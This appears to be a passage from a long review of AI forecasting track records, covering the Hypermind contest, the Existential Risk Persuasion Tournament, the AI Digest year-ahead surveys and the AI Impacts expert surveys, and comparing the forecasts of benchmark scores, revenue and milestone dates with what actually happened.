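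Hypermind's crowd had four more weeks, until 14 August, and did worse overall. On MATH, its distribution was narrower than the others and still contained the actual score, so Steinhardt ranked it first there. On MMLU, the actual score was far outside its distribution for the second year running. In July, the crowd's median MMLU forecast for the following summer had been 72.5%. Steinhardt had said publicly that this looked too low, because combining two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give 74.2%.

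It isn't clear why two crowds differed so much on the same question. One participant thought Hypermind's traders were less informed, and suspected that displaying current scores had led the less knowledgeable ones to make lower forecasts. Hypermind's figures may also have included old forecasts that nobody had updated.

The same participant had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. Another reader objected that prediction markets are supposed to reward inside information, and a third replied that trading on it would betray whoever had shared it in confidence. Public forecasters can know the published research well and still be months behind the few people who have seen unpublished results.

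Because Steinhardt had published his reasoning, he could check whether his forecasts had been accurate for the reasons he gave. For MATH he had expected gains from larger models, more training on mathematical text and better step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI researchers set the record by fine-tuning GPT-4, a stronger model that was probably also better at step-by-step reasoning. But they trained it on only 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematics, compared with 26 billion for Minerva. Steinhardt had not considered that the next record-holder might be trained on less mathematics. He had also forgotten that newer models would be trained on more general data as well as being larger. These two oversights pushed his forecast in opposite directions, so part of its accuracy may have been luck. On MMLU he had correctly expected most of the gain to come from larger general-purpose models, though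 he probably underestimated how much they would help.

The contest's rules also affected how accurate the forecasts looked. The OpenAI researchers had another method that scored about 10 points higher on MATH, but it didn't count because its training data broke the rules. If it had counted, the result would have been close to 80%, probably well above Steinhardt's median, and he would have seemed too cautious on both benchmarks. Shortly after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%, but it also broke the rules, which banned calculators. One of the people who set the forecasting questions explained that a short script can solve many competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers, which no longer tests mathematical problem-solving.

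Sarma and colleagues write that both AI experts and superforecasters in the experiment "systematically underestimated" progress between 2021 and 2023, with results in the far right tail of their forecast distributions. That is a fair description of the forecasts for MATH and MMLU in 2022 and of Hypermind's crowd on MMLU in 2023, but not of Steinhardt's or Metaculus's forecasts for 2023, which were about right. Steinhardt and Metaculus's forecasters had the advantage of starting just after Minerva, when the biggest jump was already known.

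### The 2024 and 2025 rounds

Steinhardt does not appear to have published an evaluation of the last two rounds. Metaculus ran a parallel question on the best MATH scores, which opened in July 2022 and attracted 60 forecasters. Metaculus closed the question on 29 June 2025 and then listed it as awaiting resolution, scheduled for 29 August.

Even without official results, we can calculate a minimum error for the original MATH forecasts, because a record can't fall. The best score had reached 69.6% by June 2023, so it was at least that high in 2024 and 2025. In August 2021, Hypermind's crowd forecast 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, which was too low by at least 38 and 17 points. These minimums don't apply to forecasts that entrants revised later, which would show whether the crowd eventually caught up.

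### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. The institute wanted to find out whether people who disagreed about these risks could persuade one another, and whether accuracy on short-term questions was correlated with any particular view on the long-term ones.

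*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated the questions and forecast again. The institute would award prizes for accurate 2024 and 2030 forecasts after those dates. It also rewarded persuasive arguments, so participants, unlike Hypermind's entrants, had an incentive to share their reasoning.

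By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong …*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the benchmark scores AI systems achieved. QuALITY, the third benchmark in the table, tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
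| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 30.0% | 12.2% |

These figures seem to be the chances that each group gave to a score at least as high as the real one. If so, a calibrated forecaster would average about 50%. On three independent questions, that forecaster would average as low as the experts did about one time in eight, and as low as the superforecasters did about one time in 120. The same language models drove progress on all three benchmarks, so such low averages are more likely than these odds suggest. The experts' record could be ordinary bad luck, but the superforecasters' is much harder to explain that way. Both groups did worse on a fourth question, about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

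The superforecasters had started out even lower. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they submitted their forecasts. They seem to have missed the news, perhaps because they were short of time. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, but Steinhardt pointed out that they may have heard about Minerva sooner. If so, part of the first-stage gap between the groups arose because the experts kept up with the field, not because they were better at judging where it was going.

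By the final stage the superforecasters had learned the news. At least one participant had also read Steinhardt's evaluation of the Hypermind contest, and took it "as a warning to not underestimate future progress". Both groups knew about the first miss and adjusted for it, but their final forecasts for 2024 were still too low.

Steinhardt compared the groups in August 2023, before any of the 2024 scores were known, by using Metaculus's latest forecasts in place of the outcomes. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. The chances of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile were 15% and 30%. He expected the experts to come out ahead, and they did. He had previously thought, based on hallway conversations, that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. He now suggested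 that experts do better when they have to write down numbers and have some money at stake, or that the ones who agree to do so are better forecasters to begin with.

The experts' distributions still had a weakness in the upper tail. Their median for MATH in 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%. Metaculus gave a 15% chance of a score above their 95th percentile and only a 7% chance of a score above his. Steinhardt attributed the difference to practice, because beginners tend to make their 95% intervals too narrow.

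### Better on AI, but no better overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. This gap was not statistically significant.

The climate questions help explain how the experts could lead on AI without leading overall. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI, which advanced quickly, but less accurate about climate technology, which did not. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year,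 whereas the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

The experts may have led on AI because they understood the technology better, or because specialists generally tend to expect a lot from their own field and in AI this happened to be right. A handful of AI questions can't settle which explanation is correct, especially as few AI specialists took part. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* had to group AI specialists with other experts because so few of them answered the questions it covers.

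Those questions concern the cost of training AI models, and the experts' forecasts on them were only slightly higher than the superforecasters'. The superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year and the experts by 6% to 20%, while the research group Epoch estimated 34% to 91%. Some participants argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, or that the existing rate of growth couldn't last. Epoch's range is only an estimate, so it doesn't prove them wrong. But the experts' spending forecasts suggest that their higher benchmark forecasts did not come from expecting a surge in investment.

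The other questions probably reduced the experts' advantage further, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Anyone who gives such an event a low probability scores well, so good and average forecasters get similar scores on these questions. Averaging them with a few questions on AI can almost eliminate even a clear lead on AI.

### Against simple baselines

Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, the distance between the 50th and 3rd percentiles. But individual participants, including superforecasters, failed to beat either a no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities, for which these simple methods are hard to beat.

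The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation. Taking a median cancels errors in different directions, but it can't remove an error that most people share, and most participants' forecasts on the AI benchmarks were too low.

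The institute's summary gives the baseline result for all subjects together, and the comparison with a no-change forecast is unlikely to hold for AI benchmarks. On MATH, the record was about 50% when participants made their final forecasts in October 2022, and the experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%. Any score above about 65% is closer to 80% than to 50%, and the record had passed 65% by June 2023. The experts' median therefore beat the no-change forecast, whatever the exact score was in 2024.

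Trend extrapolation is harder to judge. In July 2022, a forecaster who assumed that the next year would repeat the previous round's gain would have predicted about 85% for MMLU, roughly a point below the actual 86.4%. The Hypermind median at the time was 14 points too low. The same method would have predicted about 94% for MATH, which was 24 points too high and worse than the 19-point error from assuming no change. MMLU had been climbing steadily, whereas the MATH "trend" was a single jump. Two benchmarks are too few to show which result is more typical.

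### What short-term accuracy says about longer forecasts

Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of each long-term risk. A good score on those questions is therefore little reason to prefer one participant's estimate of the risk from AI by 2100 over another's.

Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives a reason why skill may not carry over. Questions that take many years to resolve give forecasters few chances to check their predictions and learn from their mistakes. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. They cite a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA from 2011 to 2015, in which systematic scoring identified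 people and methods that clearly beat the baselines. Steinhardt's design also included yearly scoring, and he had hoped that a year of practice would mean fewer surprises. Hypermind's second large miss on MMLU suggests that one round of feedback is not always enough.

The next large batch of the persuasion tournament's questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

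## Year-ahead surveys for 2025 and 2026

Most entrants in the Hypermind contest and the persuasion tournament expected too little progress on language-model benchmarks. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that publishes AI explainers and demonstrations, put similar questions to people who expected a great deal of progress. Its survey asked them to forecast benchmark scores, risk levels, company revenue and public concern for 31 December 2025, eleven to thirteen months ahead.

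The 421 respondents were volunteers, recruited mainly through X and AI Digest's newsletter. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, found that 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

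### Five benchmarks

All five benchmarks relate, some loosely, to the skills needed for AI research. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified uses real software issues from GitHub, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, OSWorld tests ordinary computer use, and FrontierMath contains extremely hard mathematics problems.

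| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Predicted share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |

The share of the actual gain that forecasters predicted averages 0.90. These forecasts were far better than those of Hypermind's crowd in 2022, which predicted about 0.13 of the gain on MATH and 0.40 of the gain on MMLU. However, several figures in the table are less reliable than they appear.

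The largest miss was on Cybench, and it was slightly larger than the survey's starting figure suggests. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) acknowledges that the survey gave respondents an outdated record of 35%. The US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model, and starting from that figure, the predicted share is 0.46. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found two likely causes. Some respondents argued from how hard the tasks seemed without extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because of the scrutiny that would follow. Anthropic did publish a high score, with Claude Opus 4.5 solving 32 of the 39 tasks the company had managed to set up.

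Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The benchmark's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the start and end scores come from substantially different tests. The RE-Bench outcome comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have scored higher, which would make the forecast too low.

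The survey listed earlier OSWorld records, so the respondents' forecast can also be roughly compared with trend extrapolation. The best score had doubled from 12.2% to 24.5% in about eight months. Adding the same number of points per month gives 43% for the end of 2025, which is much less accurate than the respondents' 60%. Doubling every eight months gives 69%, which is more accurate than their forecast.

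### The o3 announcement

About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported scores that changed two of the starting values. The FrontierMath record rose from 2% to about 24%. Of the 413 forecasters on the final leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it.

The FrontierMath forecast looks like the most accurate of the five because its pooled median of 40%, which was almost exactly right, fell between the forecasts of two groups that were both wrong. Epoch AI puts the median at about 30 points below the outcome for people who responded before o3 and about 10 points above it for those who responded afterwards, which implies forecasts of roughly 11% and 51%. The early group predicted less than a quarter of the year's gain, and o3 passed their median before the year began. The late group predicted about 1.6 times the gain that remained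 after o3.

Part of the late group's error may come from a change in who ran the test. OpenAI had produced the 24% figure itself, but Epoch AI's own evaluations determined the outcome, and its best result for o3 was 18.7%. The group probably also overreacted to o3. The person who wrote Epoch AI's analysis had publicly predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50%, and later blamed this partly on reading too much into one jump.

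On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues did not accept the score, which they understood to be the best of five attempts. Using 71.7% as the starting score lowers the forecast's skill against a no-change forecast from 0.73 to 0.23, although the forecast and the outcome are unchanged. Respondents who expected a score near 90% argued that companies were optimising for this benchmark and that scores tend to climb quickly in the middle of the range. Epoch AI found both arguments reasonable and the shortfall slightly puzzling. At least one of the models it had tested had solved each of 87% of the problems, so a forecast of 88% required a single model to solve about as many problems as all of them combined.

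### Why short and long timelines scored alike

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The early group's mean accuracy score across the five benchmarks was −0.014 and the later group's was 0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

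The outcomes explain most of this. Forecasting above the median improved accuracy on Cybench and OSWorld but reduced it on SWE-bench Verified. On RE-Bench and FrontierMath the median was nearly right, so moderately high and moderately low forecasts were about equally accurate. People with long timelines can also expect fast progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects human-level AI to take decades. He disagrees with people who expect it soon largely about how much benchmark scores mean for real work.

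Survey respondents who expected human-level machines later forecast the benchmarks just as well as those who expected them sooner. This weakens an inference in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* by AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and helped run the survey. The organisation concluded that "naively" the world was roughly on track for human-level machines in 2030, because respondents' median date was 2030 and their benchmark forecasts were about right. The same reasoning would support the later dates too.

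The respondents' uncertainty was about right on the benchmarks. Between 127 and 149 people gave usable 80% intervals for each benchmark, and about 81% of these intervals contained the outcome. These hundreds of intervals are not a strong test of calibration, because they all cover the same five results, which tend to rise together. In a slower year for AI, the same intervals could have been too high on all five.

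Self-selection limits the result further. A group that expects rapid progress will do well in a year of rapid progress, even if its members have no special skill. Recruitment clearly matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on a recruited panel expected a score of 14% on a coding benchmark in 2026, and GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The AI Digest result shows that a group of enthusiasts could forecast these scores reasonably well for one year, but not that AI researchers in general would have done so.

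### Risk levels

Four questions concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company rates its models' dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. Respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise during 2025.

| Risk | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
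| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Not resolved |

The median probabilities have a Brier score of 0.258 on the three resolved questions, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to each. Without the chemical and biological question, whose resolution was disputed, the score would have been 0.141. OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, dropping persuasion and redefining the biological and chemical category. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected the question to resolve as ambiguous. They later resolved it as yes, and Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the original standard.

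If the yes resolution is correct, respondents made an understandable mistake. A high rating required a model either to help an expert develop a new kind of threat or to give meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued that models couldn't help develop new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but they overlooked how useful a model could be to a novice. The two questions about rises from a low to a medium rating were easier and resolved within months because of OpenAI's Deep Research and o3-mini.

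### The revenue miss

The survey also asked for the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the actual figure, the worst result for any question with intervals.

Part of the miss probably came from an outdated starting figure. The survey put combined revenue at $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had already reached $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would give $21.8 billion from the $6.4 billion starting point. Epoch AI did a similar check with lower growth. It found that many respondents had assumed revenue would grow two to three times a year,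 and even threefold growth from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for between a fifth and two fifths of the $14.4 billion miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year.

Confusing annualised revenue with the year's total could also have lowered the forecasts. Of the 33 respondents who explained their answers, nine clearly used annualised revenue and two the annual total, while the others didn't make clear which they used. Anyone who multiplied the survey's figure by an expected growth rate would have avoided the problem.

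The respondents were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone, but a simple extrapolation of revenue would have beaten their median forecast. According to figures the survey gave them, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $1.6 billion to $3.6 billion in the eight months to August 2024, and Anthropic's rose about tenfold in the fifteen months to December. Continuing each company's growth rate to the end of 2025 gives about $18.2 billion for OpenAI and $6.3 billion for Anthropic. The total of $24.5 billion is still too low, but the median forecast was lower, with more than twice the error.

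The error shrank as the date approached. In August 2025, the estimate from 13 forecasters on the same question was $29.9 billion (Metaculus, *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported*, 2024). By then, they had seen more than half the year's growth.

Respondents overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and about 0.4% had been naming computers or advancing technology. The median forecast was 2%, roughly the share who name crime or education, but the outcome was 0.625%. A forecast of no change would have missed by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the median forecast. Some respondents with the highest forecasts expected job losses and worries about AI safety to cause a sudden rise in attention. Epoch AI suspects that many others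 just picked a small round number.

### The survey for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. It covered benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", the extent to which AI speeds up people's work. Some questions replaced single benchmarks with broader measures. One was about the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 37 benchmarks. Another was about the doubling time of METR task length instead of its level at the end of the year.

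Manifold opened play-money markets on the same questions. Their prices are separate from the survey's median forecasts and kept changing after the survey closed, but they indicate what traders expected:

- In April, Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* had a median of about 174, up from a record of 154 when the year began.
- In May, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* had a median of about 68% on the benchmark's hardest set of problems.
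- Prices in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a median of about 3.9 months.
- Prices in Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* implied that Americans who saw more drawbacks than benefits would outnumber those who saw more benefits by about 14 points, compared with 11 points in the previous poll.

The answer to the doubling-time question comes from a line fitted to the record-setting models of the preceding twelve months, so it depends on late-2025 results as well as on progress in 2026. A forecaster could therefore be right about the year's best model and still get the doubling time wrong. One trader pointed out that METR had revised the late-2025 figures upward, which raises the start of the line and makes later progress look slower.

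All these questions run to 31 December 2026. Revenue has the clearest provisional figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) takes its number from the company's securities filing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports no growth in two months. That conflicts with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, whose sources had put OpenAI close to $70 billion in late September. The provisional total for the two companies is about $131 billion using the later OpenAI figure, or up to $151 billion using the earlier one. xAI adds little, since its revenue was below $1 billion a year in late 2025.

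The total combines revenue figures that are calculated differently. According to Epoch AI, when customers buy access through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. The Anthropic figure also dates from two months before the usual year-end date, and Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, notes the warning in the filing that growth may slow sharply.

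Trend extrapolation may be too high this time rather than too low. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was growing 3.4 times a year and Anthropic ten times, and that the two would meet at about $43 billion in August 2026. Continuing those rates to December gives a combined total of about $157 billion, which is higher than either provisional total, though a strong finish by Anthropic could still make up the difference.

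### Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, finished third in the 2025 survey. She had submitted her answers on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3. In a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that her forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and that her revenue forecast of $17 billion had been much too low. Her third-place finish despite that revenue forecast suggests that many other respondents made the same error. Cotra noted that her mistakes were the opposite of what people usually believe, which is that forecasters underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate practical usefulness.

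She then published forecasts for the end of 2026, including one for METR task length that already looked too low by March. Her other numerical forecasts were these:

| Quantity | Latest value in January 2026 | Median forecast | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | Not given |
| Combined annualised revenue | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion |
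| Americans naming technology as top problem | 1% | 2% | 1% to 7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | +4.4 points | +4 points | −10 to +8 points |

The index forecast almost entirely extrapolates the existing trend of 15.5 points a year. Cotra described her revenue forecast of $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the starting figure, and a fivefold increase would have been about $152 billion. Both provisional totals for 2026 are above her median and well inside her range. Her favourability forecast uses a poll in which optimists outnumbered pessimists, while the AI Digest survey used one with the opposite result, so the choice of poll could affect the result more than a year of changing opinion.

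Cotra also named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. The results below are her provisional judgments on all ten as of 13 August, which she made with help from two AI models (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

| Field | Easier task | Status | Harder task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
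| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done, but possible by December |
| Game design | Write a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Write an excellent game, such as a ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Done in spirit |

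Mathematics was well ahead of her expectations. Several AI systems earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. She hesitated over the journal paper only because some readers doubted that AI could explain its results well enough, and her hesitation came before the larger results of the autumn. Logistics and video were roughly on schedule, and games and game design were slightly ahead.

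Cotra estimated that, overall, AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A rough count supports the lower end of that range. Her probabilities implied five successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August at a steady pace, and she counted about four. But several verdicts were close calls, and changing one would put progress either on schedule or more than 60% ahead. She had also chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which she thinks makes them easier for AI than most real work.

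She gave much lower probabilities to four extreme outcomes in 2026: 10% for nearly full automation of AI research, 5% for AI that outperforms the leading human expert in every field, 2.5% for AI that could sustain itself without people, and 0.5% for a permanent loss of human control. In August, after easier milestones had come early, she saw no need to raise these probabilities automatically. If none of the four happens by the end of the year, that will be only weak evidence about her judgment, because a forecaster who gave each outcome half or twice her probability would also have expected none.

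## Surveys and panels of AI experts

AI Digest's respondents were volunteers, and most of them already expected rapid progress. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, instead invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, whatever their views. It ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methodology (2025) described the 2024 results as still to come. The dates for many of the 2016 forecasts have now passed, so that survey offers a rare test of how well ordinary AI researchers forecast.

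### How the surveys arrive at a date

The organisers list tasks, such as folding laundry or proving new theorems, and ask when each will be "feasible" for AI. In the 2023 survey, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do the task within a year if it chose to. Each respondent considers only a few tasks. Most of the questions about the 32 tasks in 2016 received between 24 and 52 answers, and each of the 39 tasks in 2023 received about 250.

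The organisers ask a randomly chosen half of respondents how many years it will be until the task has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and ask the rest how likely it is to be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. They fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

Averaging respondents' curves gives a different result from averaging their dates. Suppose one respondent's curve reaches 50% after 5 years and another's after 20. If both curves are exponential, the simplest kind of gamma curve, their average reaches 50% after about nine years, while the average of the two dates is 12.5 years.

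The method is poorly suited to short horizons. Respondents who get the fixed periods never give a probability for anything sooner than ten years, so the early part of their forecast depends entirely on the assumed shape of the fitted curve. When the published date is three or four years away, half of the evidence behind it comes from that assumption.

### What became of the 2016 dates

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives the median forecast for every task, in years from the survey in May and June 2016. The table compares six of these forecasts with the date of the first public system that arguably did the task.

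| Task | Median date | First plausible success | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | Pluribus (Carnegie Mellon and Facebook), July 2019 | 0.5 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time | Mid-2022 | AlphaStar (DeepMind), October 2019 | 2.5 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Early 2025 | Agent57 (DeepMind), March 2020 | 5 |
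| Write Python code for simple algorithms | Mid-2024 | Codex (OpenAI), July 2021 | 3 |
| Write a history essay that earns a high school grade | Start of 2026 | ChatGPT (OpenAI), November 2022 | 3 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 (DeepSeek), November 2025 | 24 |

AI completed all six tasks earlier than predicted. It took almost nine tenths of the predicted time for poker, about two thirds or less for the next four tasks, and under a third for the Putnam. But the table includes only completed tasks, so it leaves out any that are overdue. The median forecast was that AI would fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by the start of 2022, but no robot was close to that speed at the time.

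Levermore (2023) avoided this selection problem by scoring all 32 tasks in March 2023. By his estimate, the researchers had expected nine to be done by then, and ten were. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to be done sooner by the same factor (0.29). So in early 2023 there was no sign that researchers had been too cautious overall.

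Levermore concluded that the experts had done a fairly good job. They got the total number of successes about right but showed little ability to tell which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every task on the list the same 28% chance, for a total of nine expected successes, would have scored 0.216, almost the same as the experts.

A recount today would probably make the researchers' forecasts look more cautious than they did in Levermore's count. Many of the tasks with median dates between 2023 and 2026 involve language or speech, such as translating text, answering open-ended questions and reading aloud like a voice actor, and AI has improved quickly in these areas since that count.

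### Whether a task has been done

Several dates in the table depend on a generous reading of the task. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, but every hand began with full stacks of chips, whereas players in the World Series of Poker can run out of chips. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players, but that doesn't show it could beat the best of them. AI Impacts' full wording also requires the system to play from a video of the screen, but AlphaStar received data directly from the game.

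The Python task is even harder to judge. The system must write a program such as quicksort, a standard sorting method, given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Codex wrote the required code easily, but it had seen many quicksort programs during training, so a strict judge could say it never did this task.

The word "feasible" causes a different problem, because a lab may be able to do a task long before it does it. Levermore counted only public successes and acknowledged that labs may have achieved more. A public demonstration therefore gives the latest date on which a task could have become feasible. If the six successes in the table are genuine, the researchers' predicted dates were too late by at least as much as the table shows.

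### How the dates moved between surveys

The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and the 2023 survey had 2,778. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11. On average, it moved one year earlier. The date by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved much further, from 2060 to 2047. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, it had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060.

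A 13-year revision in little more than a year suggests that researchers react to progress more than they foresee it. The earlier forecasts may still have been reasonable, since good forecasters also change their minds after a surprise. But GPT-3 had appeared in 2020, and it hardly affected the date that the 2022 respondents gave for human-level machines.

Another team's survey gives further reason to doubt that researchers' expectations had been moving steadily. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) resurveyed, in 2019, some of the people who had answered in 2016. The group's date for human-level machines had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. Its dates for several nearer milestones had moved earlier.

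*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the journal version of the later AI Impacts surveys. It compares forecast dates for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey, and 15 had moved later. This is partly because the organisers kept every 2016 task on the list, whether or not they thought AI had already done it, and their method can't produce a date in the past. The 2016 forecast for poker was early 2020, for example, so it could only move later when researchers were asked again in 2022 and 2023. That limit can't account for all 15 tasks, because only about half a dozen of the 2016 dates fell before the 2022 survey. Some respondents may also have read the tasks strictly or not known what existing systems could do.

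Forecasts for the tasks that researchers had considered most remote moved the other way. The date for the Putnam moved from 2050 in the 2016 survey to 2033 or earlier in the 2023 survey, and the date for routinely proving new theorems good enough for top mathematics journals moved from 2059 to 2045. The 2023 respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove such theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. Even 2045 now looks far too late for the theorems, since Cotra judged a similar task "done in spirit" in August 2026.

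The 2023 survey added seven tasks, including some that are now ordinary work for AI agents. The median respondent expected that by 2028 AI could build a website that takes payments, or fine-tune a language model. Of the tasks expected within ten years, respondents expected AI to take longest to find and patch a security flaw in a popular open-source project, longer even than to outrun the fastest humans over five kilometres with a two-legged robot. In August 2025, less than two years after the survey, autonomous systems in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found and patched previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

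### Framing and non-response

Respondents answer the two wordings very differently, even though both call for the same information. In 2023, those who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put human-level machines 17 years away, while those who were given fixed periods and asked for probabilities put them 34 years away. That gap was larger than the much-discussed change in forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

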